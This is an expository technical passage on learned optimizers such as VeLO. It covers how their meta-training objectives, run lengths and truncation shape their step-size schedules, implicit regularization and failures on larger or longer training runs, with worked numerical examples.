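Metz and colleagues drew VeLO's tasks from image classification, image compression and generation, language modelling, and the training of other learned optimizers. A fully connected classifier, for example, had up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units and took images between 4 and 32 pixels wide. Its activation function could be an ordinary ReLU or an unusual function such as a sine.

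One of their alterations to these tasks multiplies the initial weights by a constant $c$, between 0.001 and 1,000, and divides by $c$ again whenever the optimizee uses them. The optimizee's outputs stay the same, but the gradient for each stored weight and the effect of changing that weight are both $c$ times smaller. Gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate therefore learns $c^2$ times more slowly, or 100 times for $c=10$. VeLO's formula cancels most of this effect when one constant applies to a whole tensor, because the tiny network's inputs stay the same and $\lVert p\rVert$ grows with $c$. In some tasks each weight has its own constant, which the formula cannot cancel.

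Other alterations made the gradients worse. In 8 per cent of tasks, VeLO received a noisy estimate from evolution strategies instead of the ordinary gradient, and in 5 per cent, the gradient arrived one to eight steps late. A rule that depended on clean, prompt gradients would have scored lower on these tasks. But every optimizee started from random weights, and no run went past the length that VeLO had received as an input, so the outer loop could not penalize a rule for relying on either regularity.

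Both rules in each mirrored pair trained the same initial network on the same batches, so that chance affected them equally. The full-length runs lasted 200 to 20,000 steps for most of meta-training, and up to 200,000 steps in its last phase.

Each run was scored by its final training loss, but losses on different tasks have very different scales, so a plain average across tasks would let a few dominate. Metz and colleagues therefore rescaled each task's estimated outer gradient to length one before averaging. Suppose raising a single parameter would lower the final loss on one task at a rate of 100 and increase it on two others at a rate of 0.01. The plain average favours raising the parameter, while the rescaled average favours lowering it, because that reduces the loss on two of the three tasks. They concede that with this method there is no longer a well-defined meta-objective. The formula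 $L(\theta)$ describes how each of VeLO's runs was scored, but only roughly describes what the whole process minimized.

Metz and colleagues also adjusted the meta-training by hand as it ran, over about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips. After 17 days on the smallest tasks, they saw signs of overfitting in their evaluations and moved to larger ones. When some evaluation runs began to diverge, they returned to an earlier version of the rule and doubled the number of tasks per update. Later, because VeLO did badly on long runs, they raised the maximum run length tenfold. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". VeLO's parameters therefore reflect their judgements about these evaluations as well as the formal score.

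### VeLO's step sizes

To find out how VeLO uses its progress inputs, Metz and colleagues trained the same two optimizees with planned lengths $T$ from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. In every run, the loss dropped sharply just before the planned end. Since the drop moved with $T$, it must depend on the progress inputs and not only on the optimizee's state.

In measurements on three small networks, VeLO's steps grew quickly at the start and shrank gradually later. People often build this pattern into hand-designed optimizers as warm-up and decay, but nobody had programmed it into VeLO. Step sizes also differed between tensors of the same network, in some cases by a factor of a million, a wider range than any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison produced.

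A later experiment in *PyLO* (2025), which describes a library of learned optimizers for PyTorch, fits this picture. The experiment multiplied each rule's steps by a hand-written schedule that declines along a cosine curve. The schedule kept μLO, a smaller learned optimizer, stable on ImageNet for 150,000 steps instead of 65,000, but VeLO hardly improved. *PyLO* suggests that VeLO adapts by a different internal mechanism. VeLO may have gained little because it already had a good schedule, but the experiment doesn't show this.

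### Inside a smaller optimizer

All of this describes VeLO from the outside. Maheswaranathan and colleagues went further with simpler optimizers. They trained a separate one on each of three tasks, which ranged from linear regression to training small neural networks. Each optimizer was a single recurrent network that ran separately for every weight and received only that weight's gradient. We can write it as

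$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,g_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+r^\top h_{t+1}$$

where $h_t$ is the network's hidden state, a long list of numbers that serves as its memory, $F$ is the learned function that updates the state, and $r$ is a learned list of coefficients that turns the state into a weight change.

Their main tool was the update function, the plot of weight change against gradient. For a recurrent network, this plot depends on the hidden state. If we hold $h$ still and vary $g$, we get one curve, $r^\top F(h,g)$, and a different $h$ gives a different curve. The steepness of the curve at $g=0$ is the effective learning rate:

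$$\alpha(h)=-\,r^\top\frac{\partial F}{\partial g}(h,0)$$

The height of the curve at $g=0$ is the step the optimizer would take with no gradient at all.

Many of the curves flatten out at both ends. Beyond a certain size, a larger gradient produces hardly any more movement, so one extreme batch cannot move a weight very far. People often build a similar limit into optimizers by hand through gradient clipping, which has a sharp cut-off, whereas the learned curves flatten gradually.

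To find momentum, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that no longer change when the gradient is zero, so that $h^*=F(h^*,0)$. Near such a point, a linear approximation describes the network well:

$$h_{t+1}-h^*\approx J\,(h_t-h^*)+b\,g_t,\qquad J=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h},\quad b=\frac{\partial F}{\partial g}$$

The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, determines how a disturbance to the state fades or persists. It mixes the entries of the state together, but we can usually choose new coordinates, along its eigenvectors, in which each coordinate evolves separately. If $z_j$ is the $j$-th of these coordinates, $\lambda_j$ its eigenvalue and $b_j$ the corresponding part of $b$, then

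$$z_{j,t+1}=\lambda_j\,z_{j,t}+b_j\,g_t=b_j\big(g_t+\lambda_j\,g_{t-1}+\lambda_j^2\,g_{t-2}+\dots\big)$$

The last expression assumes that the state started at the fixed point. It is a weighted sum of past gradients, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda_j$ per step. Standard momentum keeps a running total $m_{t+1}=\beta m_t+g_t$ and moves the parameter by $-\alpha m_{t+1}$, so $\lambda_j$ plays the same role as the momentum setting $\beta$. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, a gradient's effect fades over about $-1/\ln 0.9\approx 9.5$ steps, and with 0.99 it fades over about 99.5. Ten steps after a gradient arrives, a coordinate with eigenvalue 0.9 still holds 35 per cent of its effect, while one with eigenvalue 0.5 holds 0.1 per cent.

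The weight change is a weighted sum of these coordinates, plus the constant $r^\top h^*$. A network with several large eigenvalues therefore has momentum on several timescales. The constant must be close to zero for training to settle. Otherwise, the weight would keep drifting after the gradient vanished.

The optimizers also adapted their learning rates to the gradients. RMSProp does this by dividing the gradient by the square root of an average of squared gradients. The learned optimizers kept no such average and used their hidden state instead. When the gradient stays constant, this state settles at a point that depends on the gradient's value. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that these points lie along an S-shaped curve and that the steepness of the update function varies along it, so persistent gradients change the learning rate by pushing the state along the curve. They also found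 that effective learning rates varied by layer and parameter type, as Metz and colleagues later did for VeLO.

### A schedule that runs without gradients

Momentum, clipping and adaptation all respond to gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found another mechanism when they replaced every gradient with zero from the start of a run. The hidden state kept changing for many steps before it settled, and as it changed, so did the steepness of the update function, which sets the learning rate. In the optimizer for linear regression, the learning rate first rose and then fell. The network had no progress switches or other way to track time, so the timing came from its hidden state.

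A rule with one number of memory shows what this implies:

$$s_{t+1}=0.99\,s_t,\qquad \Delta w_t=-(0.01+0.09\,s_t)\,g_t,\qquad s_0=1$$

The learning rate starts at 0.1 and declines towards 0.01, regardless of the gradients. On the loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, starting at $w=0$, the rule brings the weight to within 0.04 of the optimum in 50 steps. But if the first 500 batches don't involve this weight, its gradient is zero for those steps, and the learning rate has fallen nearly to 0.01 by the time the gradient appears. The next 50 steps then leave the weight 1.8 away from the optimum.

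This rule therefore partly encodes an expectation that most of the useful information about the task will arrive early. If the runs in meta-training were like that, the outer loop would reward the schedule. The schedule does not encode where the optimum is, though, and given enough steps the weight still reaches 3. If we remove the constant 0.01, the learning rate declines to zero, and after the same delay the weight moves only from 0 to about 0.2 and stops. The rule still has no preferred value, since a weight that starts at $w=6$ stops at about 5.8. In both runs the learning rate shrinks too quickly for the weight to reach 3. This is a loss of competence, although the first run alone could look like a preference for small weights.

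VeLO receives the planned run length $T$, so it can stretch its schedule over a longer run. A clock inside the hidden state has no access to $T$, so without gradients its schedule takes the same number of steps in a run of 1,000 steps as in a run of 100,000. Hand-designed optimizers can also have fixed schedules, but people can read and change those. The learned schedule is encoded in the parameters of $F$, and a user would find it only by running a test like the one with zero gradients.

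Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is correlational. The optimizers contained these mechanisms and trained quickly, but that doesn't establish how much each mechanism contributed. Each optimizer's mechanisms were also tuned to its training task, so the schedule learned for linear regression may not appear in optimizers trained on other tasks. These optimizers were far smaller than VeLO and had no hypernetwork or signals passing between tensors.

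### Steps that leave the loss unchanged

An update function describes one weight at a time, so it can miss patterns in how the weights move together. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) studied these patterns in LSTM optimizers of the kind Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced. It used the symmetries found in many networks, which are ways of changing the weights without changing the output.

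In the smallest example, a network multiplies its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Making $u$ four times larger and $v$ four times smaller changes nothing about the output. The gradient is

$$\big((uv-1)\,v,\;(uv-1)\,u\big)$$

and its dot product with the direction $(u,-v)$ is always zero. That is the direction that trades one weight against the other, so gradient descent with very small steps never moves along it. Every hidden ReLU unit has the same kind of symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights.

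Moving along the symmetry can still be useful. The points $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(1,\,1)$ both have a loss of zero, but the loss surface is about eight times more sharply curved at $(4,\,0.25)$. Gradient descent diverges near that point if the learning rate is above about 0.125, while the limit near $(1,\,1)$ is 1. A rule that moved the weights from the sharper point towards the flatter one would not lower the loss immediately, but it could then take larger steps.

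Sobotka and colleagues measured how far each optimizer's updates departed from the constraints that symmetries place on gradients. Their learned optimizers departed much further than gradient descent or Adam. Large departures almost always accompanied the fast drop in loss at the start of training. Lion, which was found by automated search and gives every weight a step of the same size, also broke the constraints. When Sobotka and colleagues added a penalty for these departures to the meta-objective, the resulting optimizers performed much worse.

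This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the optimizer. It shows that learned optimizers need to be able to break the constraints, but the reason may have little to do with flatter regions. Any rule that clips each weight's gradient separately also breaks the constraints, so the penalty may have hurt performance by discouraging clipping. If learned optimizers do move weights toward regions where training is easier, the current inner loss only partly describes what their updates improve, even on familiar tasks. An outer loop that scores whole runs would reward such steps whenever they helped before the run ended.

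### Turning the rule into a formula

Another way to interpret a learned optimizer is to replace it with a readable formula. Zheng and colleagues did this in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022), partly because it is otherwise unclear what the optimizer has learned. An exact formula would allow the kind of analysis that worked for Oja's rule.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested how far the approach extends by applying it to learned rules for reinforcement learning. They fed the rules artificial inputs and used an evolutionary search to find formulas with matching outputs. One of the rules, OPEN, is a learned optimizer with twelve inputs per weight. Six of these are gradient averages, and the others include the weight's depth in the network and a measure of how inactive the next neuron is. Goldie and colleagues found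 that the approach did not scale well to rules with many inputs or to recurrent rules. The search software can favour simpler formulas, but they consistently got better reinforcement learning results by picking the formula that matched the learned rule most closely.

A formula that closely matches the learned optimizer's updates on artificial inputs could still miss part of its implicit objective. A small constant pull on the weights contributes little to any single update, so the formula could omit it and still match closely. Over thousands of steps, that pull could determine where the weights settle, and only a comparison of whole runs would reveal the omission.

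VeLO is recurrent and has dozens of inputs, the two features that made formulas hard to find. Metz and colleagues listed reverse engineering it as an open question in 2022, and nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of an optimizer that size. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still describes the internal states of learned optimizers as opaque, and suggests basing their updates on interpretable measurements. Limited use may partly explain the lack of analysis. In the conference version of *PyLO*, Janson and Thérien (2026) call VeLO the best-performing publicly available learned optimizer, but note that researchers seldom use it.

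## How the meta-objective shapes what the optimizer aims at

VeLO's parameters are hard to interpret, but we know they were selected to minimize the training loss at the end of each run. Other groups have selected their rules by average training loss over the run or by performance on validation data, and most have used much shorter runs than users need. Each choice favors different behavior, some of which keeps the inner loss high for part of a run or moves the weights toward values that the inner loss doesn't favor.

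### One problem, three scores

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, study a "noisy quadratic". This is a bowl-shaped loss in which each batch of data gives the right curvature but puts the lowest point in slightly the wrong place. Here is a version with two weights:

$$\ell(u,v)=\tfrac12\,u^2+\tfrac12\,(0.01)\,v^2$$

The surface is a hundred times more sharply curved along $u$ than along $v$. Suppose the gradient for $v$ is exact, but the gradient for $u$ is $u-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a new random number at each step with mean 0 and variance 1. The run starts at $u=1$ and $v=20$, where the loss is 2.5. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, each step changes the expected square of $u$, and $v$ itself, as follows:

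$$\mathbb{E}[u^2]\leftarrow(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\alpha^2,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-0.01\,\alpha)\,v$$

With $\alpha=1$, every step replaces $u$ with the latest noisy estimate, so $u$ always contributes 0.5 to the expected loss. With $\alpha=0.1$, $u$ averages over many estimates, so its contribution falls to about 0.026, but $v$ moves ten times more slowly. The table compares the expected loss under four schedules.

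| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Average loss over 200 steps | Loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.37 |
| 1 throughout | 2.14 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 1 for 98 steps, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1 for 178 steps, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.94 | 0.084 |

An outer loop choosing among these schedules would pick the constant low rate if it scored ten-step runs, the switch at step 98 if it scored the average loss, and the switch at step 178 if it scored the final loss. No other switch time gives a lower average loss than step 98 or a lower final loss than step 178. The inner loss is the same in every case, so it can't explain why the chosen schedules differ.

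### Scoring the end of the run

With the late switch, the loss is still 0.56 at step 178 and then drops to 0.084 in the last 22 steps. The loss in VeLO's runs similarly drops sharply just before the planned end.

On an image classifier and a small language model, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's step sizes, besides warming up and decaying, grew slowly between an early decay and the final one. They had not seen this in other optimizers. The noisy quadratic offers one possible reason. Large steps in the middle of a run make progress along the shallow directions, and when only the final loss is scored, the noise they add does no harm if smaller steps remove it before the end.

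Metz and colleagues chose the final loss as the meta-objective because they believe it is often what matters most to users. They found that targeting the final loss produced optimizers that reached lower losses than targeting the average loss did, though these optimizers had a higher loss partway through a training run.

Because the loss falls sharply only near the planned end of a run, stopping early gives a worse result than planning a shorter run. In the two-weight example, stopping the fourth schedule at step 160 leaves a loss of 0.58, whereas a schedule planned for 160 steps could have reached 0.15. Mid-run comparisons are also misleading. People who train many networks often stop the worst ones partway through, but a high loss under VeLO may only mean that the final drop has not happened yet. Continuing a run past its planned end also causes problems.

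### Scoring the average

Maheswaranathan and colleagues scored their optimizers on average training loss. The learned optimizer beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam on this measure in all four tasks, even though they had tuned each of those three over 2,500 combinations of settings. In linear regression, however, momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run, after the learned optimizer had stopped making much progress. The learned optimizer still had the better average because it lowered the loss earlier, when the loss was large.

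When the outer loop averages the raw loss over training steps, early progress dominates the average. Lowering the loss from 10 to 5 one step sooner takes 5 off the summed loss, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 for the last 500 steps takes off only 4.5. If the outer loop averaged the logarithm of the loss instead, every halving would count equally, and late progress would matter much more.

Early progress is useful to someone who needs a reasonable network quickly or doesn't know how long the run will last. It also suits an agent that has to act while it learns. But Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the average loss because they wanted a training signal from every part of the run, so the emphasis on early progress was a side effect. *Celo2* also targets the average loss. Emphasizing early progress works against users who need a precise answer, as people who fit a linear regression often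 do.

### Runs that are too short

Meta-training needs thousands of inner runs, so they are usually much shorter than the runs in which people will use the rule. Wu and colleagues show that short runs favour learning rates that are too low, or that decay too soon, and call this short-horizon bias. In the table, a learning rate of 0.1 does best after ten steps because it quickly removes the noise in $u$. Its slow progress in $v$ only matters later.

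The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. If we remove the noise from the example, a learning rate of 1 is best at every horizon, because it takes $u$ to its optimum in one step and also moves $v$ faster. If we keep the noise but remove $v$, the best learning rates are $\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14$ and so on, which make $u$ the plain average of its starting value and all the estimates so far. Wu and colleagues prove that in this one-weight case, choosing the best rate for the very next step is also best for every longer horizon. Short and long horizons favor different rates when reducing the noise in one direction slows progress in another, which Wu and colleagues expect in most neural network training.

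In one experiment, the learning rate and momentum were tuned at every step of a 250-step run on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 weights. Tuning for the loss at the end of the run gave a final loss of 4.25. Tuning each step for the loss immediately after that step gave a final loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings.

They then trained a small digit classifier and fitted a decaying learning rate schedule to horizons between 100 and 20,000 steps. The schedules fitted to short horizons did better at first and then fell behind. After 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one fitted to 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller.

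These experiments tuned a few settings of a hand-designed rule, and a learned optimizer might not have an explicit learning rate to tune. Wu and colleagues point out that it could still encode a schedule internally, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues later found learned optimizers that do. A better outer loop would not solve the problem either. In some early experiments, poor outer optimization left the settings at values that happened to work well on long runs. A more effective search would have found settings that scored better on short runs and worse on long ones.

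A rule with short-horizon bias is good at what the outer loop measured. If we specify that quantity in advance as the loss after 100 steps, it fits the digit experiment well, since the short-horizon schedules led early on and lost later. But the bias slows the rule down without changing which weights it prefers, as with the learned schedule that decays without gradients, so someone who needs a long run will find the rule less competent. In few-shot learning, where a network has to adapt from a handful of examples, the short horizon is the one that matters, and Wu and colleagues say the bias is not an issue there.

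### Long runs in short segments

Truncation can produce the same bias even when the inner run is long, because the outer loop counts only the effects each update has within its own segment. Suppose we cut the 200-step run at a learning rate of 1 into twenty segments of ten steps. In every segment, switching to 0.1 would lower the loss at the segment's end. In the first segment, the loss would be 2.04 instead of 2.14, and in the segment starting at step 100, it would be 0.35 instead of 0.72. Yet using 0.1 in all twenty segments gives a final loss of 1.37 instead of 0.54.

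Metz and colleagues saw this bias in a real network, where short segments lowered Adam's learning rate. Segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised it and reduced the outer loss. Segments early in the run pushed the learning rate up strongly, while later ones pushed it down slightly.

For their learned optimizer, they therefore lengthened the segments from 50 to 10,000 steps during meta-training. When they fixed the length at 10 or 100 steps instead, the optimizer converged poorly, and at 1,000 steps the results varied widely between attempts. *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019) similarly lengthens segments from 100 to 10,000 steps, although even these runs never train a network to completion. Moderately longer segments may not be enough to reduce the bias, since *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) argues that optimization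 is too complex to assume that the bias shrinks steadily as segments get longer.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) first meta-trained a larger optimizer on segments of 240 to 360 steps, then continued with either longer segments or persistent evolution strategies, which correct for the bias that short segments introduce. Some candidate optimizers scored the same after the first stage but responded differently to the second. Metz and colleagues could not explain why, but the score evidently did not reflect some differences between the candidates.

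Meta-training on full-length runs avoids truncation bias, but the learned rule can still depend on the length of the longest run used. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on runs of up to 100,000 steps when its meta-training maximum was 20,000, before they raised that maximum to 200,000. On some tasks the loss rose and fell erratically. Combining the gradients from ten batches into each update let VeLO process the same data in only 10,000 updates, and training became more stable and reached lower losses. The task had not changed, so the number of updates was probably a large part of the problem, though averaging gradients also makes them less noisy.

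### Scoring on validation data

A learned optimizer usually receives gradients of the training loss, but most users want a network that works on new data. In 2019, Metz and colleagues compared two versions of one small optimizer. The outer loop scored one on average training loss and the other on average validation loss. Both learned to train three-layer convolutional networks for 10,000 steps to sort small photographs into ten classes.

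On new classes, the version scored on training loss reduced the training loss towards zero faster than hand-designed optimizers, but its networks overfitted and had a poor test loss. The version scored on validation loss reached a lower test loss than the hand-designed optimizers, including Adam with tuned decay and regularization. It also generalized better on a six-layer digit classifier, which was unlike the networks used in its meta-training. The two versions had the same design and tasks, so the score most likely caused the difference, and the designers wanted this departure from the training loss.

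The 2020 optimizer also had average validation loss as its score, and it received a validation loss as an input every ten steps. Metz and colleagues kept the data for that input separate from the data for the score. To find out whether the optimizer had learned a preference of its own, they ran it on the loss

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(x-y)^2$$

which is zero everywhere on the line $x=y$. From $(3,1)$, gradient descent with small steps goes to the nearest point on the line, $(2,2)$, and stays there. Adam also went to the nearest point in their tests. The learned optimizer moved towards the line too, but its weights then shrank towards $(0,0)$.

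The gradient is zero on the line, so the current loss can't cause movement along it. The pull must come from the rule, which also takes the values of the weights as input. This pull toward small weights is implicit regularization, because nobody added it to the loss. It fits the definition of an implicit objective better than the end-of-run drop does, because it determines where the weights settle and not only how quickly they settle.

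However, $(0,0)$ is also a minimum of the loss, so in this test the optimizer only selected among equally good solutions. If its pull acts like a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, the sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest at $(0,0)$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the endpoint shows the direction of the pull but not its strength. A loss with a single minimum, away from zero, would show both. On $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, the same penalty moves the resting point to $3/(1+\lambda)$, which is 2.97 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 2 for $\lambda=0.5$, the strength of the pull in the one-weight rule.

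We also don't know whether the validation score caused the pull. The meta-training tasks included quadratic bowls and simple two-dimensional functions, and if their minima tended to lie near zero, a training-loss score could have produced the same pull. To separate the two explanations, we would need to run the test on an otherwise identical optimizer scored on training loss.

On a small residual network for classifying images, the 2020 optimizer did about as well as tuned Adam and momentum, and it didn't overfit later in the run. Meta-training on a validation score should discourage overfitting, though the experiment doesn't show whether the pull towards small weights was responsible. But when Metz and colleagues trained other image classifiers on less data, the optimizer's performance fell faster than Adam's, even though protection against overfitting matters most when data is scarce.

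A pull towards zero would also harm someone fitting a physical model whose true constants are large. Metz and colleagues warn that a learned optimizer's biases may not suit the user's goals, and that there are not yet good methods for identifying those biases. They cite Hubinger and colleagues' concern that learned optimizers could lead to advanced AI that doesn't do what its creators hoped, but they don't consider their own optimizer an immediate danger.

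VeLO was meta-trained to minimize training loss, but users usually want a model that performs well on new data. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, VeLO matched the lowest training loss from 20 runs of Adam with different settings, but it overfitted severely. Metz and colleagues suspect this happened because too little random variation was added to the training data.

Metz and colleagues could partly redirect VeLO without further meta-training. In a test on an image classifier, they replaced VeLO's training-loss input with the validation loss, while the gradients still came from the training data. Once overfitting began, VeLO took smaller steps, which slowed the overfitting. This surprised them because validation loss had played no part in meta-training. They had expected VeLO to use the loss input to detect when a run was diverging and adjust its steps. A rising validation loss may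 trigger the same response, in which case VeLO reduced overfitting without any tendency to improve performance on new data.

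## Where learned optimizers fail on unfamiliar tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained their LSTM optimizer on one digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units, varying only the initial weights and the data batches between runs. The optimizer also worked on wider and deeper classifiers, and it still outperformed hand-designed optimizers when runs lasted 200 steps instead of 100. But it failed when they replaced the sigmoid units with ReLU units without changing the network's size.

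"Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent" attributes its sigmoid-trained optimizer's failure on ReLU networks to a change in training dynamics. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to the slope of the unit's activation function. A sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, while a ReLU's is either 0 or 1. Other things being equal, the gradients are therefore at least four times larger for an active ReLU unit and zero for an inactive one. Meta-training had never penalized the optimizer for handling such gradients badly.

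LSTM optimizers can train ReLU networks if meta-training includes them. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained another LSTM optimizer on a convolutional ReLU network that classified photographs, and it also worked on photographs from classes outside its meta-training. The digit optimizer therefore probably failed because its meta-training was too narrow. The published loss curves don't show what its updates did instead of lowering the loss, but the simplest explanation is that it was no longer competent. Larger gradients can make a learned rule overshoot, just as plain gradient descent overshoots in a steeper valley.

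Some specialization may be unavoidable. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no algorithm beats random search on average across all possible combinatorial problems. An optimizer can therefore do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. The practical question is whether meta-training can cover the problems people actually have. In September 2026, van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa still described methods that learn to optimize as unreliable outside their training distribution, in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*.

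### VeLO's successes

Metz and colleagues gave VeLO a far wider meta-training distribution, and it beat tuned Adam on all 83 tasks in their main benchmark. They ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each task and worked out how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 2 means Adam would need 20,000 steps. VeLO's speed-up was above 16 on more than 14 per cent of the tasks. VeLO also beat a variant of AdamW on over 85 per cent of the 83 tasks, after they had tried a thousand settings of that variant on each task.

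VeLO also matched or beat the usual optimizers on some kinds of task that were missing from its meta-training: networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, an object detector, and a network with 200 million weights that plays 46 Atari games.

VeLO's results were more mixed on a wider set of 109 tasks, including some that use gradients from evolution strategies and some that train other learned optimizers. In their summary figures, Metz and colleagues report a median speed-up over Adam of 3.25, but a fifth-percentile speed-up of 0.03, which means Adam needs only about 300 steps to match what VeLO achieves in 10,000. These figures must include the extra tasks, since VeLO beat Adam on all of the original 83.

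Metz and colleagues also documented VeLO's failures carefully. They count any result worse than a tuned baseline as a failure, which is a high standard for an optimizer whose only setting is the planned length of the training run.

### Models far larger than those in meta-training

Few of the models in VeLO's meta-training tasks had even 25 million weights. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on vision transformers of several sizes, training each on 900 million examples, and compared it with a version of Adam that people had tuned by hand for more than a year. VeLO matched or beat Adam on the smaller models, began to fall behind at 300 million weights, and did notably worse at 650 million.

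Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a language model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens, or fragments of words. VeLO was unstable. Step for step, it did worse than an untuned version of Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, even though Adafactor's batches were a quarter of the size.

This was a single run, and the software made VeLO treat each layer separately. That put VeLO at a disadvantage because it normally shares signals between tensors and had relied on them throughout meta-training. But the restriction doesn't fully explain the failure, because VeLO under the same restriction did about as well as tuned Adafactor on a language model with 300 million weights. VeLO also failed to scale to a language model with 1.3 billion weights when *Celo2* used it as a baseline.

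Metz and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by training three kinds of network at different widths, each for 10,000 steps. VeLO kept its lead over tuned Adam on a transformer with widths from 16 to 16,384 units. On an autoencoder and an image classifier, Adam caught up as the networks grew and sometimes overtook VeLO. The way VeLO adjusts its step sizes to model size could explain these mixed results. In another test, it took smaller steps on larger transformers, as people do when they tune an optimizer by hand. But meta-training could shape this adjustment only on small models, so it may suit some large networks better than others.

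The instability of the 8-billion-weight model is a capability failure. The vision transformer result is harder to classify because we only know that the final loss was higher than with Adam, and a rule with a slightly different aim could produce the same result. The one-weight rule, which always settles at two-thirds of the optimum, would also look like a slightly worse optimizer than Adam on a loss curve.

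### Weights that kept growing

Metz and colleagues diagnosed a failure on a smaller language model, with 100 million weights. They trained it with VeLO on 20 billion tokens at various batch sizes, and many runs diverged. The activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers, kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely. They then added a penalty on large weights to the loss, with a strength of only one millionth. Training became stable, and VeLO beat Adafactor with a tuned learning rate at small batch sizes, though it still fell behind at very large ones.

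VeLO's formula could make such growth accelerate, because each step is proportional to the length of the weight tensor, so larger weights produce larger steps. The loss may do little to limit this growth. The model contained normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and can make the loss insensitive to the overall scale of earlier weights. In that case the gradient is perpendicular to those weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem a step along it always makes them longer.

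Suppose each step is perpendicular to the weights and 1 per cent as long as they currently are. The length after $n$ steps, relative to the start, is then

$$(1+0.01^2)^{n/2}$$

The weights grow by a factor of 2.7 after 20,000 steps and about 22,000 after 200,000. If each step stayed at 1 per cent of the starting length rather than growing with the weights, these factors would be only 1.7 and 4.6. The example exaggerates the problem because VeLO can also shrink its steps in other ways, but it shows how weight growth can be harmless in a short run and ruinous in a longer one. Metz and colleagues attribute the growth to the scale of these experiments, which were much larger than the tasks used to meta-train VeLO.

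The consistent growth of the weights under VeLO was most likely a capability failure. VeLO probably wasn't aiming for large weights, because the penalty changed the gradients only slightly, and VeLO followed the changed gradients and kept the weights under control. A very weak preference for large weights might also have given way to the penalty, but the simpler explanation is that the weights drifted because nothing in the original loss constrained them, and VeLO had never needed to prevent this on smaller tasks.

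### Runs of 200,000 steps or more

The last phase of VeLO's meta-training included runs of up to 200,000 steps, but Metz and colleagues found that its performance relative to other optimizers worsened as runs approached and exceeded this length. The most striking case was a graph network, which processes atoms and the links between them, trained to predict the energies of crystals. VeLO performed better in 46,000 steps than tuned Adam did in 184,000, and it kept its advantage in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or longer, it did worse than Adam and worse than it had in shorter runs.

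The trouble may have begun before the limit because of how Metz and colleagues sampled run lengths. They used a log-uniform distribution, which makes a length between 200 and 2,000 steps as likely as one between 20,000 and 200,000. Every run would then include the first 200 steps, but only 10 per cent would last more than 100,000 steps and about 4 per cent more than 150,000.

Huang and colleagues point out that the late steps are also harder to learn from. If the rule makes an error $\epsilon_n$ at step $n$, the weights at a later step $m$ differ from the ideal weights by approximately

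$$w_m-w_m^{*}\approx\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n$$

where $C_{n,m}$ describes how the error from step $n$ has spread or faded by step $m$. Late steps inherit all the earlier errors, so the loss is more likely to diverge there. When it does, the outer loop receives very large and noisy gradient estimates, which can disturb its own momentum for many updates afterwards. And because every new run starts again from random weights, the outer loop keeps spending computation on early steps that the rule already handles well.

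VeLO's decline on the crystal task looks like a capability failure with this cause. Nobody has identified another quantity that it improved in the longest runs. Metz and colleagues addressed the problem by releasing a version of VeLO with "guard rails", which automatically combines the gradients from several batches into each update if a user plans more than 150,000 steps.

### Continuing a finished run

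People often extend training after a run has ended, for example because the network could still improve. VeLO's meta-training contained nothing like this. Metz and colleagues tested it on 620 tasks, training each for 20,000 steps in total but splitting the steps between two runs. They drew the splitting point from a normal distribution centred on 10,000, and compared four ways of continuing:

- carry on with VeLO's old state and the old planned length, so that the run goes past its planned end;
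- reset VeLO completely, but keep the optimizee's weights;
- keep VeLO's internal state, but restart the step count and enter the length of the second run;
- keep both the state and the step count, but raise the planned length to 20,000.

Continuing to train with VeLO past the planned number of steps was the worst method in 52 per cent of the tasks, and in the example Metz and colleagues examined, the loss slowly diverged. VeLO's progress inputs had moved outside the range they covered in meta-training. The last of these inputs is centred on 1.1 times the planned length, so it never rose above −0.76 in meta-training. In a run planned for 8,000 steps, it reaches 0.76 at step 9,600 and then approaches 1.

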